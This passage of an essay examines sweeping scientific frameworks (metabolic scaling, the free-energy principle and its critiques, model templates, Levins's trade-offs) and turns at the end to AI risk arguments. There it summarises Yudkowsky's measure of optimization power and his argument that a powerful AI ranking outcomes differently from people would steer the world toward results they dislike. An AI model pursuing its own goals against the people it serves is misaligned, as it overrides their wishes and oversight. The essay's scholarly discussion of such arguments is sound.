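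The derivations for animals and cities have less in common than this program suggests. Both involve networks that fill a space, but the 3/4 exponent for mammals depends on identical capillaries and on pressure waves in arteries. Bettencourt's exponents depend on the cost of travel and on what people gain from meeting, which has no counterpart in blood vessels. Confirming one derivation would therefore give little support to the other.

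Companies fit the comparison with organisms even less well. In 2015 Madeleine Daepp, West and colleagues studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies and found that a company's risk of disappearing hardly depended on its age. In adult mammals, the risk of death rises with age. About half of the companies were gone within a decade, whatever their industry. The finding doesn't show that a network limits companies as blood vessels are supposed to limit mammals.

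Scaling theory still has a better record than most of the other frameworks, because its proponents made numerical predictions and stated their assumptions clearly enough for others to check. The 1997 model gave exponents for 32 features of the circulatory and respiratory systems, many of them easier to measure than metabolism. In mammals and plants, the proposed cause is also physical, and anatomists can examine it without knowing the metabolic rate. This makes a limited shared mechanism plausible, while the laws for cities so far share only the form of the equation. The numerical predictions also made failures visible. Sieg and colleagues (2009) argued that the evidence for the metabolic theory had shrunk to resting metabolism in vertebrates, the case its mechanism was mainly designed to explain.

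Researchers continue to test the theory's predictions on new species. *Divergent allometric strategies and biomass allocation patterns of four key tree taxa*, a 2026 study of trees in subtropical China, examined how leaf mass scales with stem mass, for which the theory predicts an exponent of 3/4. The exponents for Masson pine (0.79) and oaks (0.81) were compatible with the prediction, but poplar's was clearly below it at 0.65. The exponent for Chinese fir was 1.10, but its leaf and stem masses were too weakly related for this figure to be good evidence.

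## The free-energy principle

Scaling theory predicts exponents that a botanist can check by measuring trees. The free-energy principle covers far more than trees and cities, but it doesn't produce such numbers by itself, and Karl Friston, who proposed it, doesn't think it should.

### From the cortex to every "thing"

In 2005 Friston described the cortex as a hierarchy in which each level predicts the activity of the level below and receives the prediction errors. In 2006 he, James Kilner and Lee Harrison proposed a principle for the whole brain. They started from the fact that an organism can survive in only a few of the states physically possible for it. A living fish, for example, has mostly stayed in water and so avoided states that would be very improbable for a fish. Friston proposed that brains work by keeping such states rare. By 2010 he was presenting the principle as a way to unite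 several general theories of the brain.

His 2013 paper "Life as we know it" extended the claim to any system with a suitable statistical boundary, and a 2019 monograph offered a physics of "things" in general. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) traces this growth and lists applications to bacteria, plants and single synapses. The number of papers on the principle roughly doubled between 2013 and 2017, and again by 2020. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* explains the change of ambition as a shift from describing what things must do in order to exist, as biological theories usually do, to describing what things must do if they exist.

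### Surprise plus a divergence

Surprise here is a technical measure of how improbable an observation is. It equals −ln p, where p is the observation's probability under some model. Variational free energy is this surprise plus a divergence, which measures how far an estimate of the hidden causes is from the correct one.

Suppose a blackbird hears a rustle. A cat is nearby one time in five, and the probability of a rustle is 0.8 if a cat is there and 0.2 if not. The overall probability of a rustle is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so its surprise is −ln 0.32, or about 1.14. Cats account for half of the 0.32, so by Bayes's rule the probability that a cat is nearby, given the rustle, is 0.5.

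If the bird's estimate q differs from the correct probability p, the divergence is the sum of q ln(q/p) over the two possibilities, cat and no cat. It is never negative and is zero only if the estimate is correct. An estimate that stays at 0.2 has a divergence of 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.19, which makes the free energy 1.33. Overreacting to 0.9 gives 1.51, and the correct 0.5 gives 1.14, the lowest possible value. Minimizing free energy by changing the estimate is therefore the same as Bayesian inference. The bird can also act. If it flies somewhere quiet, it will observe silence, which has a probability of 0.68 and a surprise of 0.39.

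Free energy is useful because one can calculate it without knowing the surprise. It equals the sum over the causes of q ln(q/j), where j is the joint probability of the cause and the observation, here 0.16 for each cause. Calculating the surprise requires adding up the joint probabilities, which is easy with two causes but can be impossible with millions of combinations. Statisticians and computer scientists used this method before Friston applied it to the brain.

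The name comes from physics, where free energy has a similar formula. But the entropy in Friston's version measures uncertainty about the outside world, so a fall in variational free energy implies nothing about heat or work.

### The steps of the derivation

The derivation begins with a system whose states x change according to dx/dt = f(x) + noise. It assumes a steady state, in which the probability of each state no longer changes. The flow f then splits into a part that moves toward more probable states and a part that circulates among equally probable ones. For example, if dx/dt = −x + noise, with noise of a suitable strength, the steady state is a bell curve. The surprise of x is then x²/2 plus a constant, and its slope is x. "The system returns to zero" and "the system reduces its surprise" therefore mean the same thing, because surprise is calculated from how often the system is in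 each state.

The next step divides the states into four groups. In a single cell, the internal states are the cell's contents, the sensory states belong to its surface, the active states include the filaments that move it, and the external states are everything else. Internal and external states may influence each other only through the sensory and active states.

The sensory and active states form a Markov blanket if, once they are known, the internal states give no further information about the external ones. In symbols, p(external, internal | blanket) = p(external | blanket) × p(internal | blanket). The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in the 1980s for networks of variables.

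Each state of the blanket has a most probable external state and a most probable internal state. For example, if the wall of a house is the blanket, then when the wall is one degree warmer than average, the air outside might most likely be two degrees warmer than average and the room half a degree warmer. An observer can then read the room's extra half degree as a "belief" that it is two degrees warmer outside. If the pairing of internal and external states is smooth and one-to-one, and some further conditions hold, the average motion of the internal and active states reduces free energy. The internal states then appear to infer the external ones, and the active states appear to keep sensory input unsurprising.

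Nothing in the room needs to calculate anything. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) uses "belief" to mean only a probability distribution. The technical term means much less than the everyday word, as does "model" in the Conant-Ashby theorem, where any rule that assigns responses to states counts as a model.

### Three claims that go by one name

Researchers often discuss the principle together with two more specific theories, and evidence for one can easily pass for evidence for another.

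| Theory | What it states | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Free-energy principle | Systems that meet certain conditions look as if they infer their surroundings | Only an error in the proof |
| Active inference | Animals and people choose the actions that minimize the free energy they expect | Choices that a fully specified model gets wrong |
| Predictive coding | Levels of the cortex exchange predictions and errors | Recordings that lack such signals |

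A standard example of active inference is a rat in a T-shaped maze, with food in one arm and a cue at the base that shows which arm has the food. The model scores each plan by how much information it should yield and how closely its likely outcomes match the rat's preferences. Because the food is equally likely to be in either arm, looking at the cue yields ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information. If this gain is larger than the penalty for the detour, the model predicts that the rat will look at the cue first. Some researchers have also proposed active inference as a safer design for AI.

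The theory represents preferences as expectations, so a hungry rat "expects" food. This answers the old objection that an animal trying to avoid surprise would sit in a dark room forever, because darkness without food is surprising to an animal that expects to eat. The answer is reasonable, but it makes the theory's predictions depend on which expectations the modeler assigns to the animal. A modeler who chooses them after watching the rat can fit almost any behavior, so the predictions can be tested only if the expectations are fixed beforehand.

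Predictive coding is a theory about what particular cells do. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard trained a simulated predictive coding network on natural images. Its error-signaling units responded much more to a short bar than to a long one, as some cells in the visual cortex do, because long edges are common in natural images and the network's higher level could predict them. If the cortex turned out to estimate probabilities by some other method, such as random sampling, predictive coding would be wrong but the free-energy principle would be unaffected. The two coincide only under certain assumptions. *Extended predictive coding framework as variational free-energy minimisation under exponential-family assumption* (2026) proves that they match when the probability distributions belong to the exponential family, which includes the bell curve and many other common distributions.

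### Rat neurons in a dish

In the best-known test, *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks* (2023), Isomura, Kotani and colleagues, including Friston, grew cortical cells from rat embryos in a dish on a grid of 64 electrodes. A computer switched two hidden signals on and off at random, and 32 of the electrodes delivered mixtures of them as electrical pulses. Half of these electrodes followed the first signal with a probability of 75 percent and the second with 25 percent, and the other half did the reverse. The task was to separate the two signals, like picking out two voices at a noisy party.

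Each culture received 100 sessions of stimulation, each lasting 256 seconds. Over time, some cells came to respond mainly to the first signal and others mainly to the second. Drugs that made the cells more or less excitable disrupted this learning. A simulated network failed in a similar way when given a strong prior expectation that the signals were usually on or usually off.

The team then used only the first ten sessions to estimate each culture's starting connections and expectations. They assumed that the connections would change to reduce free energy, and calculated those changes over the remaining 90 sessions. Across 30 cultures, the error in the predicted connection strengths stayed below 4 percent, and the model predicted more than 80 percent of the responses in the final session.

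These predictions could have failed, and Isomura and colleagues rightly point out that merely finding a free-energy description of the data would have validated nothing. But they tested a particular model of neurons and a particular rule for how connections change. They derived the model's cost function from an equation for neural activity and showed that it has the same form as variational free energy. Someone who had written the same learning rule without mentioning inference would have made the same predictions. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the rule in these cultures, but it doesn't bear on whether every persisting system performs inference.

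The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls the result the most direct evidence yet for this kind of inference in cultured networks. A separate group has since found a similar pattern. In *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025) report that free energy fell and inference became more accurate as they repeatedly stimulated their cultures.

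### Gaps in the proof

If only an error in the proof could refute the principle, the proof needs careful checking. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) found that Friston's papers define a Markov blanket in two different ways. The 2013 paper specifies which states may influence which, while later ones require that internal and external states be independent once the blanket is known. The critique proved that neither condition implies the other.

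The house illustrates the problem. Let y, w and r be the temperatures of the outdoor air, the wall and the room, measured from their averages in suitable units. Air warms the wall and the wall warms the room, so that

dy/dt = −y + noise

dw/dt = −w + cy + noise

dr/dt = −r + cw + noise,

where c is the strength of the coupling and the three noises are independent and equally strong. Air never affects the room directly, so the first definition is satisfied. With c = 3, the correlation between air and room is 0.38. If the wall were a blanket in the second sense, the correlation would be zero among moments when the wall has the same temperature, but it is −0.36. At such moments, warm air suggests that the wall has only recently warmed up, and the room still reflects the wall's cooler past. With c = 1, the correlation goes from 0.18 to −0.04, so a weak coupling comes close to giving a blanket.

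Biehl and colleagues also found a gap in the last step of the proof. That step shows that small changes in certain states don't change the divergence between the "belief" and the correct probabilities, and treats this as proof that the divergence is zero. But a divergence can be unaffected by small changes without being zero. They concluded that the central lemma is wrong if taken at face value, but left open whether it could be repaired. They noted that their criticism doesn't affect models that simply assume that an agent minimizes free energy.

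Friston, Lancelot Da Costa and Thomas Parr had already answered an earlier version of the critique in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). They argued that the counterexamples apply to one form of the equations and don't violate the lemma's assumptions. They conceded that early papers had not explicitly stated the condition that external states must not directly influence internal or active ones.

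Aguilera and colleagues examined how often the free-energy principle's conditions hold in the simplest suitable systems, which have linear equations and weak coupling. They found an exact Markov blanket only for special combinations of parameters. The principle also requires that no circulation links the four groups of states (internal, external, sensory and active). In these systems, that condition held only when organism and environment influenced each other symmetrically, which is unusual for living things.

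Their most serious objection would apply even if both conditions held. The proof describes the average motion over all occasions when the blanket is in the same state. In the house, this would combine moments when the wall is warming with moments when it is cooling, although the room's future depends on which it is. In one of their examples, the system spirals in toward its resting point while the average motion points away from it. A description in terms of free energy could therefore get the direction of change wrong.

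In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) accepted that limiting which states influence each other doesn't guarantee a Markov blanket. They derived the exact conditions for systems whose steady-state distribution is Gaussian (a bell curve), and left it to future work to find out whether realistic models meet them.

### Blankets in large systems

One of two broader replies from defenders is to define the blanket over histories instead of single moments. If someone knows the starting temperatures and the wall's entire record, the outdoor record adds nothing to what they can work out about the room. This follows from the fact that the room and the outdoors don't influence each other directly, and it needs no steady state. The reply therefore repairs the claim of independence, but it doesn't answer the objection about average motion.

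The other reply is that Markov blankets become common as systems grow. In 2022 Dalton Sakthivadivel defined an index of how far a system is from having a perfect one, and proved that under his assumptions the index tends to zero as the number of variables increases. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, concluded that essentially all sufficiently large systems have blankets, if slightly leaky ones count. This is a fair answer to the charge that the principle applies to almost nothing. But if nearly everything large has a blanket, a biologist learns very little about cells by finding one around a cell.

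A recent simulation supports that worry. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, used a model reaction in which chemical spots grow, divide, compete and die, and compared the concentrations just inside and just outside each spot's edge in 96,315 observations. If the flow of chemicals across the edge were a Markov blanket, the two concentrations would be independent among spots with the same flow. Instead, conditioning on the flow raised the information they shared from 0.075 to 0.130 nats. The flow depends on the difference between the two concentrations, so knowing the flow and one concentration helps predict the other. Using the concentration at the edge as the blanket lowered the shared information by only about a fifth.

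A surrounding band about as wide as the spot's radius did work as a blanket. But so did an even thinner band around empty disks that Pearson placed between the spots, so the blanket was a property of the chemical field and didn't require a spot. Pearson also calculated a variational free energy for the spots. It rose before each division and fell afterwards, but so did a simple measure of how much a spot's profile differed from the average. The test shows that finding a blanket can tell us little about what is inside it. It doesn't refute the theorem, because it used averages over each region at single moments and the simulation lacked the noise that Friston's derivation assumes.

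### Blankets that move

Candle flames and organisms constantly replace their material, so no fixed set of molecules can be their boundary. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) developed an algorithm that labels each part of a system as object, boundary or environment and lets the labels change over time. They tried it on four simulations, including a burning fuse, a cell-like cluster of particles, and Newton's cradle.

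In the fuse, the algorithm usually labeled the moving flame as the object, though it sometimes chose the burned part behind it. In the cradle, it commonly treated either the swinging balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, or the still balls as a boundary between the two ends. An older method with fixed blankets found a single object around the middle ball, whichever balls were moving.

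Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that steady-state blankets are rare even in systems with the right pattern of influences. They also say that the free-energy principle alone can't determine which of the many possible partitions to use, so they choose the one that gives the simplest overall description. This rule is sensible, and the algorithm may help find objects in complicated data. But a partition chosen for its simplicity can summarize a system's behavior well without showing that the system infers anything.

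### Maps, tricks and tautologies

Philosophers have raised related objections. In "The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" (2022), Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues distinguished Pearl's blankets from Friston's. A Pearl blanket belongs to a statistical model and identifies the variables an analyst needs to consult, while a Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and the world. Adding variables to the model may change the Pearl blanket without any change in the organism, so inferring a Friston blanket from a Pearl blanket requires an argument that the mathematics doesn't supply.

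Vicente Raja and colleagues called this move "the Markov blanket trick" in 2021. They argued that once a theorist draws a blanket around a system, the mathematics allows a description in terms of inference, whatever the system does. They also argued that some interesting systems have no blanket. Ramstead's reply about large systems answers the second objection but strengthens the first.

The philosopher Mel Andrews argued in 2021 that the principle is a modeling framework, and that both its supporters and critics often mistake its mathematics for a claim about nature. Friston says something similar, but this view is hard to reconcile with presenting the principle as an explanation of life.

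In a 2023 essay, Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, called the principle an unfalsifiable tautology. He concluded that he could ignore it, because anything that follows from it also follows directly from its premises. He also thought a thermostat was easier to understand as a feedback controller than as a system performing active inference. The first argument is not enough on its own, because it would also justify ignoring every theorem, and many theorems save a great deal of work. The thermostat argument is better, because describing a thermostat in terms of inference saves no work.

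### The comparison with Hamilton's principle

Friston and his colleagues accept much of this. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* describes the principle as "(almost) tautological" and probably not useful in itself, just as no one can learn to throw a ball from Hamilton's principle of least action. But with the right details, a physicist can use Hamilton's principle to calculate the ball's path. Similarly, they argue, a researcher can simulate an organism's behavior by adding a generative model, which is a set of assumptions about how hidden causes produce observations.

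Usefulness is a fair standard for a principle, but the comparison only partly holds. To predict a ball's flight, a physicist inserts formulas for its kinetic and potential energy. The only constant that matters is the strength of gravity, which others have measured by dropping other objects. A ball thrown straight up at 10 meters per second should rise 5.1 meters, ignoring air resistance. The same formulas work for other balls and, with the general law of gravity, for the moon.

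Generative models rarely transfer like this. Researchers usually infer them from the same organism whose behavior they want to explain, and even Isomura and colleagues had to estimate starting values separately for each culture. Their successful predictions are still the kind of use the defense requires. But as Biehl and colleagues pointed out, a model that assumes an agent minimizes free energy doesn't depend on the disputed proof. Such a model can succeed even if the general principle is wrong, so its success gives the principle little support.

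Recent critics have mostly objected to the principle's generality. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports the complaint that active inference's predictions are too similar to those of other theories to be falsifiable. In *A Drive to Survive* (2025), the philosopher Kathryn Nave argued that organisms, which continually rebuild themselves, lack the kind of stability the principle assumes. *A Matter of Time* (2026) keeps Markov blankets and active inference as tools but calls them "derived redescriptions". Its own theory explains agency by how an organism's processes maintain one another, and it denies that having a Markov blanket makes a system alive or an agent.

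## Why the frameworks left tools rather than universal laws

The table sets each framework's boldest claim beside the highest grade that any of its claims earned outside the framework's original field.

| Framework | Boldest cross-domain claim | Highest grade reached | Tool still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | All purposeful behavior requires negative feedback | Shared mechanism: thermostats and body temperature | Stability analysis of feedback loops |
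| Information theory | Bits measure the limits of perception, memory and heredity | Advance prediction: the blowfly's eye | Entropy and channel capacity |
| General systems theory | The same principles hold for all systems, whatever their parts | Shared equation: the logistic curve | Growth curves for fish |
| Catastrophe theory | Sudden changes of every kind take a few geometric forms | Advance prediction: light caustics | Analysis of folds and cusps |
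| Dissipative structures and maximum entropy production | Systems with a steady flow of energy, even societies, settle where they generate entropy fastest | Shared equation: heat flow on Earth and Titan | Rate equations for pattern formation |
| Complex adaptive systems | General principles govern economies, embryos and immune systems | Shared mechanism: hitchhiking in genomes and genetic algorithms | Agent-based models |
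| Self-organized criticality and scale-free networks | Power laws in nature and society have a common origin | Shared equation: avalanches in rice and brain tissue | Network models and tests for power laws |
| Scaling laws | Universal laws of size hold for organisms, cities and companies | Shared mechanism, tentatively: mammals and plants | Body-size equations in ecology |
| Free-energy principle | Everything that persists acts as if it infers its surroundings | Re-description | Models of inference and choice |

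Some of these grades are debatable. Counting the 2020 lockdown forecast would raise complex adaptive systems to the grade of advance prediction, but that forecast relied on data about one economy, not on any principle about adaptation. The free-energy principle's successful predictions about rat neurons were within neuroscience, the field where it began. However these cases are graded, each grade in the third column applies to a much narrower claim than the one in the second.

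### Why equations travel and evidence doesn't

Most of the surviving tools are model templates, which need a new interpretation and new evidence in each field. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, who introduced the idea of templates in the early 2000s, argues in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines* (2019) that a purely formal template has no empirical content. For example, the same growing network can represent citations between articles or contacts between people. The mathematics is identical, so any difference in what the two models imply about the world must come from what the dots and lines stand for.

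The Lotka-Volterra equations are a good example:

dx/dt = (a − by)x

dy/dt = (ex − c)y.

In these equations, x grows on its own and shrinks when y is plentiful, while y shrinks on its own and grows when x is plentiful. Andrews recounts in *The math is not the territory* (2021) that Alfred Lotka proposed equations of this form for chemical reactions in 1910. In 1926 Vito Volterra used them to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic had become more common and their prey scarcer when the First World War interrupted fishing.

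Both populations rise and fall in cycles, with averages of c/e for the prey and a/b for the predators. If a is 6, c is 4, and b and e are both 1, in suitable units, the averages are 4 for prey and 6 for predators. Fishing that removes both kinds at a rate of 1 lowers a to 5 and raises c to 5, so both averages become 5. Stopping the fishing therefore leaves fewer prey and more predators.

In 1967 the economist Richard Goodwin published equations for booms and slumps that had the same form as the predator-prey equations, with employment in place of the prey and labor's share of national income in place of the predators. In his model, high employment raises wages, which cuts profits and investment, and employment then falls. Economists could reuse existing mathematical methods for solving the equations. But data on fish catches aren't evidence about wages, and the result about fishing can't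 be applied to an economy until someone finds a process that reduces employment and labor's share at the same rate. Goodwin derived his equations from economic assumptions, and his coefficients depended on other economic variables.

Humphreys recommends checking such assumptions directly in each new field rather than relying on its resemblance to the old one. Sidney Redner did this for preferential attachment, using more than a million citations in the journal *Physical Review*. The rule held for papers with up to 100 citations. Humphreys found no conclusive evidence that preferential attachment was the right model for the growth of the World Wide Web.

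Different assumptions can also lead to the same template, as with power laws, so Humphreys says that templates unify representation but not necessarily explanation.

Knuuttila and Loettgers (2023), in *Model templates*, argue that Humphreys's formal templates leave out what makes researchers want to borrow them, and that a template also includes general concepts and typical problems. One of their cases is a 1975 model of spin glasses, magnetic alloys in which each atom's neighbors pull it in conflicting directions. Because no arrangement satisfies all these pulls, the alloy has a very large number of local energy minima, like valleys in a landscape. John Hopfield used such minima to store memories in an artificial neural network.

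Computer scientists applied similar ideas to the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. With 50 cities there are 49!/2 possible tours, or about 3 × 10⁶². A method called simulated annealing, which imitates the heating and cooling of metal, often finds a good tour, though not necessarily the best. It occasionally accepts a longer tour, which helps it escape from a local minimum. Anyone can check the length of a tour by adding up the distances, without accepting any analogy between the problem and magnets. Tools outlast the frameworks used to promote them in large part because users can judge a tool by its results on the problem at hand.

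The concepts that make a template attractive can also mislead because, as Andrews notes, interpretations from the original field often come along with the mathematics. The name "free energy", for example, suggests heat and work. Barabási and Albert similarly used the physics of phase transitions to support a universal role for scale-free networks, a claim that Knuuttila and Loettgers are skeptical of.

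### Levins's trade-off

The ecologist Richard Levins gave another reason why general models so often disappoint. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), he imagined a complete model of several evolving species in a changing environment. It might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, some of which would take a lifetime each. Even if someone could solve the equations, nobody would understand the answer. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins argued that they can't maximize generality, realism and precision all at once.

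Fishery biologists gave up generality to make precise predictions about particular stocks. Physicists who entered the field tended to give up realism, using Volterra's equations even though they omit time lags and the effects of crowding. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict only the direction of a difference, such as whether tropical species should have broader diets than temperate ones.

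A framework general enough to cover cells, markets and societies may still give exact numbers, as the logistic curve did for the American population, but then its equations leave out things that matter in particular cases. Or it may allow for nearly everything, in which case it predicts very little. Many of the tools in the table became useful when someone gave up that generality. In a later paper, Levins gave the example of the exponential growth equation, which is very unrealistic for populations in general. Bacteriologists still use it to tell species apart by applying it only to the phase in which bacteria grow exponentially.

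*A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins, 1993) answered two critics who had argued that a model can improve in all three respects together. Levins agreed that a poor model can, but claimed that a good model eventually reaches a point where improving one quality worsens another. *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs, and Theoretical Population Biology* (Odenbaugh, 2003) also rejects the critics' argument. *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* treats a related trade-off as dependent on context, not as a strict limit. Even a context-dependent trade-off is enough to explain the record of the nine frameworks, since their developers rarely had the data to improve everything at once.

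Levins also proposed testing general results by deriving them from several models with different simplifications. If the models give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification, or as he put it, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". For example, three quite different models all predicted that uncertain environments favor species that can live in a wide range of conditions.

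Other results fail this test. The logistic equation can imply that species able to multiply faster have smaller average populations, because a high growth rate r also speeds up their decline whenever numbers exceed the ceiling K. But if predators remove a constant fraction p of the population per unit of time, the population settles at K(1 − p/r). With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, that is 500 animals when r is 0.2 and 800 when r is 0.5, so the faster-growing species has the larger population. The sandpile model had the same weakness, because its power law disappeared in real piles whose grains gathered momentum. Even when models agree, their agreement is not evidence from nature, and they may all share a false assumption.

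### Anderson on levels

In *More Is Different* (1972), Philip Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental physics, but denied that scientists could start from those laws and reconstruct the world, moving from one level of organization to the next. His first example was the quantum-mechanical rule that a system in a truly unchanging state has no electric dipole moment, or lasting separation of positive and negative charge. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a negative end and a positive end, but it turns inside out about 30 billion times a second, so the two directions cancel out.

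Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy as ammonia, flips at a tenth of ammonia's rate. Phosphorus trifluoride should flip in theory, but nobody had observed it flipping at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule with about 40 atoms never flips. The rule is still true of sugar, but it doesn't help a chemist, who has to start from the molecule's fixed shape. A principle can therefore remain correct at a higher level while explaining almost nothing there.

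Anderson doubted that complexity in the simplest physical cases had any useful parallel in biology and culture. *Pluralistic Modeling of Complex Systems* raises a similar doubt about comparing how particles form atoms and molecules with how people form groups and states. The historian of mathematics Giorgio Israel went further in a 2005 abstract, which Shalizi reproduces in *Complexity (and/or "Complex Systems")*. He argued that complexity science becomes more restrictively reductionist than classical science when it claims to treat physical, biological and social problems together.

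Anderson still saw value in work across fields. He pointed out that biochemistry had transformed genetics, and in *Is Complexity Physics?* (Anderson, 1991) he welcomed specific, testable mechanisms that occasionally connect two subjects. But he feared that complexity science would end up like general systems theory, which he called "premature and intellectually lightweight". A principle could still hold at many levels, but his argument means that its success at one level is weak evidence that it holds at another until someone explains why the differences between the levels don't matter.

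### Regularities and resemblances

The frameworks also began from different kinds of evidence. Kleiber had measured metabolic rates decades before West and colleagues proposed a cause, and Laughlin measured the contrasts in a fly's surroundings before predicting how its cells would respond. Zeeman began with a resemblance between a dog's change of mood and a fold in a surface, and Kauffman began with a resemblance between attractors and cell types.

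A measured regularity gives later researchers something definite to explain and recheck. Biologists who rechecked metabolic scaling found that no single exponent holds, but they learned how the exponent varies. Starting with measurements doesn't guarantee a sound result, though. Work on scale-free networks also began with data, and better statistical tests later cast doubt on many of the reported power laws.

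### Three unifications that worked

Some very general theories have succeeded, including thermodynamics. It implies that no engine running in a cycle between a hot reservoir at temperature T₁ and a cold one at T₂ can convert more than a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat it absorbs into work. For 500 K and 300 K, the limit is 40 percent.

The limit is provably the same for steam, air or any other working substance. If an engine were more efficient than a reversible one, it could drive the reversible engine backwards as a heat pump, and together they would move heat from cold to hot without outside work, which the second law forbids. The theory also made risky predictions. In 1849 James Thomson used it to calculate that pressure should slightly lower the melting point of ice, and his brother William confirmed this by experiment the next year.

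Universality classes have a comparable explanation of why details don't matter. Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, illustrates what such an explanation requires with a traveler who finds that the youngest child in every house sleeps with the head lower than the feet. Each family gives a different reason, such as growing taller or keeping cool, so the traveler still doesn't know why all the families do the same thing. A satisfactory explanation of why fluids and magnets behave alike has to identify features they share and show that these are sufficient for the common behavior.

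Franklin concludes that one version of the renormalization group does this, although physicists can't in practice write equations for all the details that distinguish materials in the same class. Physicists using another version calculate exponents only for a representative model and assume the other materials in the class behave like it. The calculated exponents closely match measured ones, so the theory has also passed tests it could have failed.

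This success shows that a result can validly carry over from one system to another even when the two don't share a mechanism. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that a very crude model can explain real systems if one can show why the details that distinguish those systems are irrelevant. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* adds that modelers often use such models for systems with very different causes. But nobody has shown why the details that distinguish earthquakes from stock prices are irrelevant.

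Natural selection works under conditions that biologists can check: individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and the variation affects how many offspring survive. Biologists can predict the spread of a gene without the details of physiology, because those details affect it only through fitness, or reproductive success. Levins called such a quantity a sufficient parameter. If carriers of a gene variant leave 1 percent more offspring than others, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 per generation. The variant then spreads from 0.1 percent of a large population to 99.9 percent in about 1,390 generations, whether it improves eyesight or digestion.

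The concept of fitness can become empty too, if biologists infer it only from which variants spread. But the theory of natural selection also makes predictions from independent facts. In 1967 William Hamilton considered insects whose offspring mate where they hatch. If only a few mothers lay eggs at a site, brothers mostly compete with one another for mates, so each mother should produce fewer sons than daughters. In the simplest model, the best share of sons is (n − 1)/2n for n mothers, which is a quarter for two mothers and nearly half for many. Later experiments with parasitic wasps found that the share of sons rose with the number of mothers.

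### Selection, absorption and fairness

The nine frameworks may be a biased sample. People remember sweeping theories partly because they collapsed, and a successful one may become part of physics or biology. *Universal Complexity Science and Theory of Everything* includes chaos theory and synergetics in its list, and adding chaos theory to the sample here would have improved the record. In the 1970s Mitchell Feigenbaum found that many simple systems become chaotic through a series of period doublings as a control setting changes, with the gap between doublings shrinking by a factor of about 4.67 each time. He used renormalization to explain why most details of the equations don't affect this number. In 1982 Albert Libchaber and colleagues measured a value of about 4.4 in heated mercury.

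The objection is correct that we can't use the table to estimate how often unifying frameworks fail, because that would take a list drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes. It weakens the explanation offered here less, because much of the evidence comes from comparisons within a single framework. Thom's theorem, for example, succeeded with light and failed with prison riots, and the difference was that the potential was known in optics. Feigenbaum's result also fits the explanation, since he stated which equations it covered, explained why other details don't affect it, and derived a number that could be tested by experiment.

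A second complaint is that the successful parts of a framework lose their label. Shalizi described cybernetics as a science that seems to have "dissolved into the others", leaving ideas such as feedback as "common currency". A history that counted only research still published as cybernetics would badly underrate it. The last column of the table includes such tools under any name. But other fields absorbed a way to analyze feedback loops without adopting the claim that all purposeful behavior needs one.

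Frameworks can also get undue credit for tools that predate them. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories were designing feedback amplifiers in the 1920s, and Harry Nyquist published his test for their stability in 1932, eleven years before "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology". The logistic curve and variational methods are also older than the frameworks that adopted them. Spreading these tools to new users was valuable, but it is not evidence for the frameworks' universal claims.

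Finally, it may be unfair to expect laws in biology and social science. Horgan cites the biologist Ernst Mayr's view that biology resists mathematics because every organism is unique and changes from moment to moment. Levins pointed out in 1993 that a generalization can be worth having even if it holds only for "most" tropical forests or "most of the time". If so, a few exceptions shouldn't count heavily against a framework.

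This is a good reason not to demand exact laws, and the four grades don't. A forecast about one lake or one species of wasp can earn the highest grade, and a survey of enough forests can refute a claim about most of them. The frameworks' own advocates demanded universality. If general laws are rare in these fields, a single law covering cells, markets and societies is less likely, and anyone who proposes one has more to prove.

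## Theories of optimization and agency in AI risk arguments

Nobody knows which designs future AI will use, so some arguments about its dangers start from theories meant to cover any capable goal-seeking system. Supporters of these theories hope to infer how a powerful AI system would behave without knowing how it works inside.

### Optimization in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who helped start the debate about AI risk, proposed a single measure of optimization for evolution, brains and machines in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). An observer ranks every possible outcome by how much the optimizer prefers it, then finds the share of outcomes at least as good as the actual one. The optimization power is the base-two logarithm of 1 divided by that share. For example, ten books can stand in 3,628,800 different orders. Someone who wants them in alphabetical order and achieves it has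 exerted 21.8 bits of optimization power, while an order that barely falls within the best eighth represents 3 bits.

Yudkowsky argues that anyone who knows what a powerful optimizer prefers can predict that the world will end up in a state it ranks highly, even without foreseeing how it will get there. He applies this to AI, concluding that people would probably dislike the result if an AI system were powerful enough and ranked outcomes differently than they do.

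The number of bits depends on which outcomes the observer counts as possible. If a room could otherwise have any temperature from 0 to 40 °C with equal probability, a thermostat that keeps it between 19 and 21 °C exerts 4.3 bits of optimization. If the possible range is 10 to 30 °C, the same thermostat exerts 3.3. Quastler's estimate of the information in an organism had the same weakness. A commenter objected that the measure ignores the number of trials. Someone who shuffles the books a million times and keeps the best order gets about 20 bits with hardly any skill.

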